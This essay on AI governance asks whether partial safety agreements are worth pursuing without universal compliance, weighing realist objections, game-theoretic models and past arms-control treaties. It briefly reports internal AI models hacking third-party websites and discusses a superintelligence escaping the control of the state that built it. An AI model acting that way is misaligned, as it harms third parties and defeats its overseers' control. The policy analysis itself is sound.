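# Is partial AI alignment worth pursuing without full global agreement? The realist objection to treaties and the answers to it

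## What partial alignment means, and which AI agreements exist

An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and the public intend. The harm a misaligned system can do, by pursuing aims that either did not intend, depends on its capabilities. A chatbot with the wrong aims gives bad advice, but an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself and may have access to computer networks, bank accounts or weapons, could do harm that people notice too late to stop. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and no single authority governs them all. Some of these companies and their governments may agree on how advanced AI should behave, while others refuse to join, or join and cheat.

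The number of companies that align their AI systems doesn't by itself determine how much safer the world becomes. Suppose ten careless companies lead the field, and five of them then align their systems. The world might be about half as dangerous if each careless company adds a separate share of risk. It might be hardly any safer if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because five companies are still building them. It might even be more dangerous if the careful companies fall behind and the careless ones come to lead the field.

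### Three meanings of "partial"

"Partial alignment" can refer to coverage, degree or content, and arguments about it often go wrong because people use the term in different senses.

Partial coverage means that some systems are aligned and others are not, as in the example of the ten companies. This is the sense that matters when asking whether an incomplete agreement is worth having. A rough real-world example dates from November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety declaration in Paris and Google and Meta did not. That is only partial coverage of a promise, since the signers' systems may or may not be aligned.

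Alignment is partial in degree when a single system is imperfectly aligned. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third-party websites. The companies paused training on their new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their internal safeguards. These failures occurred even though both developers had put effort into alignment and nobody had refused to join an agreement.

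An agreement is partial in content if it sets one or two rules and leaves everything else open, even if every country joins and obeys it. For example, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Both governments could follow it fully while companies in both countries trained systems that deceive their own operators.

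These senses interact, which makes simple counting treacherous. The usual defence of partial agreement holds that each system brought into line leaves one fewer misaligned system in the world. That treats alignment as all or nothing. A developer that adopts a common standard may only move its systems from badly aligned to fairly well aligned, and if the standard has little content, its systems may meet every requirement and still pursue aims that nobody intended. The number of signatories is therefore at best an upper estimate of how many developers have changed from careless to safe because of an agreement. (Some developers outside the agreement may of course align their systems anyway, for commercial reasons or because their own engineers insist on it.)

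### Joining an agreement and keeping it

The claim that "universal compliance" is impossible conflates two conditions that can fail separately. Universal participation means every state, or every developer that matters, has joined. Full compliance means all who have joined do what they promised.

A state or company that has joined an agreement is a party to it, and one that has not is a non-party. Defection means breaking an agreement one has joined, openly or in secret, so a non-party can be reckless but cannot defect. For example, OpenAI could defect from an agreement it has signed, but China cannot defect from the Paris declaration, which it did not sign, whatever Chinese developers do.

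If five of the ten companies join an agreement and keep to it while the other five stay out, compliance is full but participation is half. If all ten join and five secretly skip the safety tests they promised to run, participation is full but compliance is half. Both cases leave five careless companies, but the second is harder to deal with. When the careless companies stay outside the agreement, everyone knows who they are, and governments can watch them, restrict their supplies or prepare defences against their systems. When they cheat in secret, the honest companies may believe they are protected and prepare for nothing.

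Verification lets states check whether others are secretly breaking an agreement. For AI, it could mean having outside evaluators test a model before its release, or inspecting the data centres where companies train models. Requiring parties to report their own accidents is a much weaker check, because it relies on their honesty. Verification cannot force a state to join an agreement, but the lack of it can keep states out, because a government that expects others to cheat undetected has little reason to restrict itself.

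Agreements also differ in legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, while a political declaration creates no legal obligations, and a signer that ignores it risks mainly embarrassment. Vague wording reduces even that risk, because a promise to act "where appropriate" lets the signer judge when action is appropriate, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that the promise has been broken.

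### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them on video, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The declaration remains open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one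 of the ten companies, Sakana AI.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Several American companies therefore signed without their government, and Britain signed, according to the Dutch list, without Google, whose AI laboratory Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

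The developers that signed commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to building mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which goes further than the many safety rules that apply only once a product reaches the public. Governments and developers together promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This matters for the agreement's coverage because even if a developer aligns a model carefully before releasing it, someone who has not signed can undo part of that work.

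The declaration's weak point is checking what developers do. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. The signers also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but the government of OpenAI and Anthropic's home country did not sign. On sharing news of serious incidents, the signers see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French presidency's English text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not, which may be only a drafting slip. The declaration creates no body to do the verifying and sets no common limit on how much risk a developer may run. Stanciuc reported that the French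 safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and on enforcement that is hard to dispute.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any AI agreement, have held separate talks with each other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue scheduled for November. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Within a week, the American position looked different. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes Trump turning down such cooperation and announcing a voluntary accord among the leaders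 of six large American technology companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint", and without a published text we can't tell which is right. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control. China's official account, in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human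 control". This is Xi's stated aim, and the wording doesn't commit either country to a particular action.

The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) recounts an interview in which he first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Later in the interview, he said the rule was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second version is narrower, because it would allow an AI system to choose and strike a single target by itself, provided that the strike did not count as a major operation. It is also unclear what involvement requires, since a human who approves a machine's recommendation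 in two seconds is involved in some sense.

At most, the US and Chinese governments have given each other an oral assurance about military use of AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), observed that the assurance appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. No one has announced any means of checking it. The incident channel would let one government tell the other about an accident, which is useful, but it would not let either examine the other's systems. Meanwhile, the rivalry continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because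 it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Binding law in Europe, and a proposal at the United Nations

Binding rules exist too, though they were written for other purposes than preventing catastrophe from misaligned systems, or reach only one market.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. Its short name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the opening day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China took no part in drafting it. Signatories are not obliged to carry out the convention until they ratify it. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least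 three Council members, have ratified it.

States that ratify the convention must make sure that the use of AI by public authorities, and by private actors working for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state has wide freedom in how it addresses the risks from other private companies, which include nearly every frontier developer. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and states may exempt activities that protect their national security. Parties report to a conference of the parties and set up oversight at home, but no international inspector examines models. Even if every country ratified the convention, its terms would still not address most of alignment.

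The EU AI Act, by contrast, places duties directly on companies. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, including Google, Meta and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

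The Act does not cover AI for military, defence or national security purposes, where states have the strongest reasons to hide what they do. Its research exemption also leaves room to dispute how much authority the Commission has over a model that a company has not yet put on the market, such as the internal models in the July hacking incidents. A developer can also escape the Act by giving up European customers, which would be costly for a company that sells worldwide but not for a military laboratory.

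On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on states to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call is not binding, and there are no commitments to verify yet. Other proposals are more ambitious. Anthropic supports a verifiable mechanism for "coordinated pacing", and some proposed treaties would halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

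### The objection and the answer

Realists in international relations hold that states put survival and power first because no authority stands above them. They doubt that every state will ever join an AI agreement and keep it. They argue that if even one powerful state stays out or cheats, the misaligned systems it builds can endanger everyone, and the states that kept the agreement will have weakened themselves for nothing.

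Defenders of partial agreements answer that an agreement can reduce a danger without ending it, since each system that is aligned leaves one fewer misaligned. They argue that a world with five careless developers is safer than one with ten, so an agreement that makes five of the ten more careful is worth having even if the other five don't join.

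## The realist argument that universal compliance is impossible

Realists start from a general theory of how states behave, and most of their argument against AI agreements would apply equally to warships or missiles. It has five steps:

1. No authority stands above states and makes them keep their agreements.
2. Each state must therefore secure its own survival, without knowing for certain what other states intend.
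3. A state that wants to survive has to care about how much its rivals gain from an agreement, as well as how much it gains itself.
4. Cheating on an AI agreement is hard to detect, and a successful cheat could win a decisive advantage.
5. So at least one important state will refuse to join, or will join and cheat.

The first four steps are premises, and the last is the conclusion realists draw from them. Critics of the realists mostly accept that there is no world government but dispute how much follows from that.

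### No authority above states

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives realist pessimism from five assumptions. First, states live in anarchy, which to realists means that no government rules over them, not that the world is in chaos. Second, every state has some ability to attack others. Third, no state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change quickly. Fourth, the most basic motive of states is survival. Fifth, states think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate. No single assumption makes a state aggressive, and survival is a defensive aim, but Mearsheimer argues that together the five lead states to fear each other and to seek as much power over their rivals as they can get. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the classic statement of modern realism, called this a "self-help"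 system because a state in danger has no higher authority to turn to for protection.

Even states that only want to be left alone can end up in an arms race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that this happens because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended. The same is true of AI. A government that trains a model to find weaknesses in its own networks can also use it to find weaknesses in everyone else's, and a rival can't tell from the model's abilities which use the government intends.

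Robert Keohane, the best-known critic of realism on this point, accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states are self-interested, but set out to show that "the characteristic pessimism of realism does not necessarily follow" (quoted in Mearsheimer). States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats now can lose the benefits of cooperation later. International institutions strengthen this effect. They make agreements easier to negotiate, settle what each side should expect, and monitor whether members comply, as *Global, selective, or both?* (von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge, 2026) summarises the theory. None of this requires an authority that can force states to comply.

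Mearsheimer replies that Keohane and his colleagues developed the theory for trade and the environment, where states' interests partly overlap, and largely ignored security. It is unclear whether AI belongs with trade or with security. Companies sell the same models to hospitals and armies, so governments have reasons to treat an AI agreement as both a commercial and a military matter.

### Two states deciding whether to race

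Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers, by holding them to agreed safety rules, or to race, by letting them build the most capable systems they can as fast as they can. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state does better by racing in either case, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing an agreement doesn't solve the problem, because each state would still do better by breaking the agreement.

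The two states can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they face the same choice every year and can see what the other did the year before. Each restrains until the other races, then races every year after that. Let *p* be the chance that the relationship lasts another year. A state that keeps restraining can expect 3/(1 − *p*) in total. A state that cheats now gets 4 this year and 1 in each later year, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if *p* is 1/3 or more, so two states that expect to continue dealing with each other could keep the agreement out of self-interest.

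This result depends on two conditions that AI might not meet. Each state must discover within the year that the other has cheated, and a year of cheating must not let the cheat dominate its rival permanently. If it did, the rival could not punish the cheat in later years.

### What rivals gain

Realists also object that the payoffs in the example leave out how much a state's rivals gain, which states care about. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argues that Keohane and others misunderstood realism by treating cheating as the main obstacle. A state may reject an agreement that everyone would keep, and that would make it richer or safer, because a rival would gain even more. In a passage that the political scientist Lieshout quotes, Grieco writes that the fundamental goal of states in any relationship is to stop others from advancing in relative capability. A partner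 may later become an enemy and use what it has gained to fight.

Suppose, then, that each state scores an outcome by subtracting its rival's payoff from its own.

| Outcome | Own payoff | Own payoff minus rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 |
| Race alone | 4 | 4 |
| Restrain alone | 0 | −4 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing now both score 0, so neither state gains from the agreement. Racing might win a state a lead of 4 and rules out a deficit of 4. Repeated dealings no longer help, because a state can't punish its rival by taking away benefits that neither of them values.

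That scoring is extreme, and Grieco's own version is milder. He writes a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the gap between them matters. If *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff, and as *k* grows, the gap eventually outweighs that payoff. With *k* = 1, mutual restraint is still worth 3 and mutual racing 1, because neither outcome involves a gap. Racing alone rises from 4 to 8, and restraining alone falls from 0 to −4. The extra reward for cheating on a partner who restrains therefore grows from 1 to 5. With these payoffs, a concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder, but repeated dealings can still sustain restraint if *p* is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent, instead of 33 per cent.

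The number of competing states also matters. Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among more than two. For example, if two of three states make a deal that benefits each by 2, neither gains on its partner and both gain 2 on the third. A state that cares about its relative position therefore has a reason to join such a deal. Snidal concluded that relative gains "cannot prop up the realist critique".

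This is only partly reassuring for AI. An agreement to share safety research or computing power among its members could work like the three-state deal, but an agreement to slow down could not, because the state outside it would gain on both members. Although many countries use AI, the United States and China lead its development by so much that their rivalry is close to the two-state case, in which concern about relative gains most hinders cooperation.

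Realists also expect rivals to cooperate when cooperation preserves or improves their position. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge give the example of the United States supporting a global ban on autonomous weapons because the ban would keep China from gaining an edge in them. Mearsheimer himself says that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power. So even a government that thinks about relative gains might sign an AI agreement if it roughly preserved the existing balance. A leader and a follower may disagree about which terms would do that, because an equal limit on both would let the follower catch up, while a freeze would lock in the leader's advantage.

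### Survival before power

A state that scored outcomes only by the gap between its own payoff and its rival's would be indifferent between safety and shared ruin. If the payoff for mutual racing changed from 1 to −100, to represent a catastrophe that destroys both states, the score would still be 0 because both would be destroyed equally. That indifference contradicts the realist view that states seek power in order to survive.

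Realists disagree about how much power survival requires. *Security Seeking under Anarchy* (Taliaferro 2000) distinguishes offensive realists, who think anarchy strongly favours expansion, from defensive realists, who think it does so only under certain conditions. Mearsheimer is an offensive realist and Grieco a defensive one. But Mearsheimer too treats survival as the basic motive and power as the best way to secure it. If racing for power endangered survival, both schools would have a reason to recommend restraint.

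In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case for cooperation on this ranking. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing dangerous even for the winner.

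One danger is war. If superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival that saw the United States about to build it would have reason to attack the data centres first. A project of that size is hard to hide. If the rival could steal the results instead, it might not need to attack, but the American lead would disappear. Another danger is losing control of the system. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. The last danger is a coup, which would be much easier for whoever controlled the system, because they would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the state had over foreigners.

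If racing is this dangerous, the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma instead. Jervis had analysed this game as the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, if both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore does best by holding back too, getting 10 instead of 2. It races only if it fears that its rival will race.

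If *q* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is the better choice once *q* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This can remain true even if states care a fair amount about relative gains. With *k* = 1 in Grieco's formula, the threshold for *q* rises to a third, and a state would prefer to race against a rival it knew to be restraining only if *k* were above 4. This agrees with Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less where the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma.

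These numbers are generous, and Katzke and Futerman give another example in which holding back is the riskier choice. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, and it considers the two equally bad. Holding back is then twice as risky as going ahead, so a state that puts its own survival first goes ahead, even though this also risks everyone else's. Restraint would be safer only if the United States were more than 90 per cent confident that China would hold back. If the risks of war and of a coup raised the danger of going ahead to 40 per cent, the required confidence would fall to 60 per cent.

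The disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous racing is to the winner, and on how dangerous governments believe it is. Jervis pointed out that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Scott Bessent reasoned like someone who thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma when he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead over Chinese ones. If both governments think they are in one, they will race, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers. Persuading them of those dangers might do more for restraint than any clause in a treaty, because they would no longer believe they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

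### Cheating that is hard to detect

Even a state that would prefer mutual restraint has to consider what happens if its partner cheats. Mearsheimer, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Charles Lipson, speaks of a "special peril of defection" in military matters. Cheating on a trade agreement costs a country's partners money, and they can retaliate, but a country that secretly builds a new weapon may be able to defeat its partners before they can respond.

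*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) applies this worry to AI. McBride and Thierer accept that inspectors can monitor treaties on nuclear and similar weapons, because those weapons often need parts that are scarce, expensive or difficult to move. Training a leading AI model is also very expensive, they write, but this is changing rapidly. To check whether a model complies with an agreement, inspectors would probably need deep access to the model, its training data and other proprietary code. They think states and companies are highly unlikely to grant this access, and note that companies refused early access even to the first government AI safety institutes.

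The point about companies has aged. The European Commission now has the power to evaluate models under the EU AI Act, so a government can get access if it has a large enough market to withhold. The point about states is harder to answer, since no such power reaches a military laboratory in another country. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection. They concede that this probably rules out arms control for AI in general, whose civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, because a project to build it would need huge data centres that other states could see from outside. (Whether verification technology can do better is a question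 for the designs discussed later.)

McBride and Thierer also claim, more broadly, that nations cheat on treaties when something threatens their security or prosperity. They give no examples, and the compliance record of treaties is more mixed than they suggest. Even if they are right, it still matters how much the cheating harms the state that keeps its word.

Jervis thought the damage a state would suffer from being cheated drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that cheating could destroy has to treat every suspicion as an emergency, while one that could survive it can wait to see what its partner does before responding. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets built the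 bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how far behind the country could safely fall, and the same question divides people who would accept an imperfect AI agreement from people who wouldn't.

A state can limit how much it loses if a partner cheats. Jervis, following Thomas Schelling, suggests splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side then risks little at any step, can check what the other has done before taking the next one, and has more to gain from continuing than from a single betrayal. Two governments could, for example, first exchange reports of AI accidents, then let outside experts test a few models, and only later limit what their developers may train. Even imperfect inspection helps because it gives warning, though it can't guarantee that a partner who is honest now will stay honest.

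The partners also don't have to trust each other or be on good terms. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies have some interests in common because they are enemies. Both want to avoid a war that neither intends, limit the destruction if war comes anyway, and spend less on preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin therefore saw arms control as part of military strategy. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can sometimes resolve their worries about cheating, and cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War as proof. The incident channel that the United States and China have announced would serve the first of these shared interests, avoiding an unintended war, and neither side would gain much by cheating.

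### Whether some state is bound to refuse

The premises make it likely that some state will stay out or cheat, and the likelihood grows with the number of states an agreement needs. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 per cent chance of joining an agreement and keeping it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 14 per cent. If the agreement needed only two states, and each had a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance would be 81 per cent. States don't decide independently, however. As with Jervis's hunters, the suspicion that one will run off gives the others a reason to do the same, and confidence can spread in the same way.

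The word "impossible" is therefore too strong for what the premises support, unless "universal" means literally every state. Most states can't build a frontier model today, and whether Luxembourg complies with a limit on training them makes little difference to anyone's safety. The realist argument is at its most serious when it concerns the few states that can build such models, and it is there that refusal seems likeliest. McBride and Thierer assert that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", and they point to China's decision not to join a non-binding plan for responsible military AI. (They also doubt that countries could agree on what alignment means, which is a separate problem about values.)

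Refusals also come from the United States. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge, who quote the speech, place him among those who see global governance of AI as useless or harmful. Universal compliance with a global authority is impossible if one government rules out such an authority in advance, and the United States is home to several of the leading developers, so his statement is better evidence for the realist conclusion than any prediction about China.

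Kratsios rejected an authority above states, which realists think could not exist anyway, but he did not rule out every kind of agreement. In the same speech he commended the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the independence of nations, and a bargain between two sovereign governments would be consistent with both. A year later his government announced an AI dialogue with China.

### Futility and disadvantage

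People draw two conclusions from the premise that some important state will refuse or cheat, often without separating them. The first is that a partial agreement achieves nothing, because the states outside it go on building dangerous systems. The second is that it harms the states that keep it, because their rivals pull ahead. McBride and Thierer argue mainly for the second. They write that if the United States accepts new limits, other nations will use the opportunity to catch up or even race ahead, so it would be foolish for the country to "tie its own hands", although they think dialogue on AI safety is wise. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge find a more sweeping version in remarks by Mark Esper, a former US defence secretary, and Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer at the Pentagon. In this version, anything that slows AI development, including cooperation among allies, helps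 the adversary.

The two conclusions need different evidence and call for different decisions. If a partial agreement were futile but did not disadvantage its members, signing it would only waste time. If it disadvantaged them but made a catastrophe less likely, they would have to weigh the disadvantage against the lower risk. The case against signing would be complete only if the agreement were both futile and disadvantageous.

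To conclude that an agreement is useless because some state will cheat, a realist also needs a claim about the technology, namely how the danger depends on the number of careless developers. The realist premises about anarchy, fear, relative gains and secret cheating don't settle this. Even if they are all true, halving the number of careless developers might halve the danger or hardly reduce it.

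Whether a state is at a disadvantage when it complies alone also depends on what the agreement requires. In the first payoff example, a state that restrains alone gets 0 and one that joins the race gets 1, because the example assumes a rule that slows its members down. A rule could instead require developers to protect their models from theft. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival who steals a model can close a technological gap at very little cost. A state that guards its models while its rival refuses to may therefore keep more of its lead than it would have without the rule, and so be better off complying even if it cares only about the gap.

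The objection is strongest against rules that limit what developers may build, because a country that follows them is at a real disadvantage if another cheats. The size of the disadvantage depends on how far ahead the cheat can get before the others notice, and on whether they are then free to resume their own work. McBride and Thierer describe the United States as the clear leader in AI, and by Jervis's reasoning a country with a large lead can better withstand being cheated for a while than one without a lead. McBride and Thierer would answer that the lead is "not a given", and a long agreement with no way out could certainly erase it. A government could meet that objection by signing a short agreement that lapses when a rival breaks it.

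## What treaties with missing or cheating members have achieved

If an agreement achieves nothing once an important state refuses to join or cheats, past treaties that such states rejected or violated should have left the world much as it would have been without them. Four treaties, covering nuclear weapons, biological weapons, landmines and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, make a reasonable test of this claim. Important states stayed out of each treaty, cheated on it or later left it.

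To judge a treaty's effect, we have to work out what would have happened without it, which is difficult. A landlocked country that promises never to build an aircraft carrier will keep its promise, but it would not have built one anyway.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It lets five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons and forbids every other party to acquire them. In return, the other parties get access to civilian nuclear technology, but they must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

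India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but North Korea still has its weapons.

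The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty failed in four countries. But in 1963 President Kennedy had warned that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states, and more than 60 years later there are nine. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections.

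Some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did try to build nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where they found in 1992, 14 years before its first nuclear test, that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. Researchers have mostly judged the treaty by whether new nuclear states appeared, according to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*. By that measure the treaty failed in North Korea, but inspections gave other governments a long warning that they would not otherwise have had.

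Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because it might have been wrong even without the treaty. American alliances also explain part of the restraint. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and American pressure helped stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why membership records can't show whether the treaty reduced proliferation. Some countries joined without ever wanting nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections stood in the way. In still others, a new government regretted its predecessor's decision to join but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. All of these countries have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb.

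Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant link.

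This kind of matching can adjust only for what researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide its intentions. If such governments also tended to stay out of the treaty, the comparison would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their answer the most credible statistical one so far, but suspects that no definite answer is possible because membership was not assigned at random. Few countries have ever built a bomb, and the dates of secret programmes are uncertain, so reclassifying a handful of cases can also change a result.

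Even so, this record suggests that the treaty was not futile. Pakistan did respond to India's programme with its own, as realists would predict of neighbouring enemies. But Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 although Israel stayed outside, and most of the world also joined despite the holdouts.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty, ratified it, and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

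Other governments had hints of the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But Western governments began to grasp the programme's scale only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992. The treaty had neither prevented nor exposed well over a decade of cheating by one of its two most powerful parties.

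The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme and destroyed its stocks, but not because of the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty opened for signature, partly because they added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons.

*Our WMD treaties are working* is more favourable, concluding that the agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have curbed the spread and use of these weapons, though some more than others. A plausible reason in the biological case is that no government now openly claims a right to such weapons, so one that wants them has to work in secret, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, train troops or buy equipment. The evidence is weaker than for nuclear weapons, though, because a government that hides a programme also hides any effect the treaty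 had on it.

The Soviet case also bears on the second realist conclusion, that agreements disadvantage the states that keep them. The Soviet Union, the main enemy of the United States, cheated for years on a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and the United States survived. American nuclear weapons provided the margin of safety that Jervis thought decisive. A country without that margin might have been badly harmed by keeping to the ban.

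### Landmines

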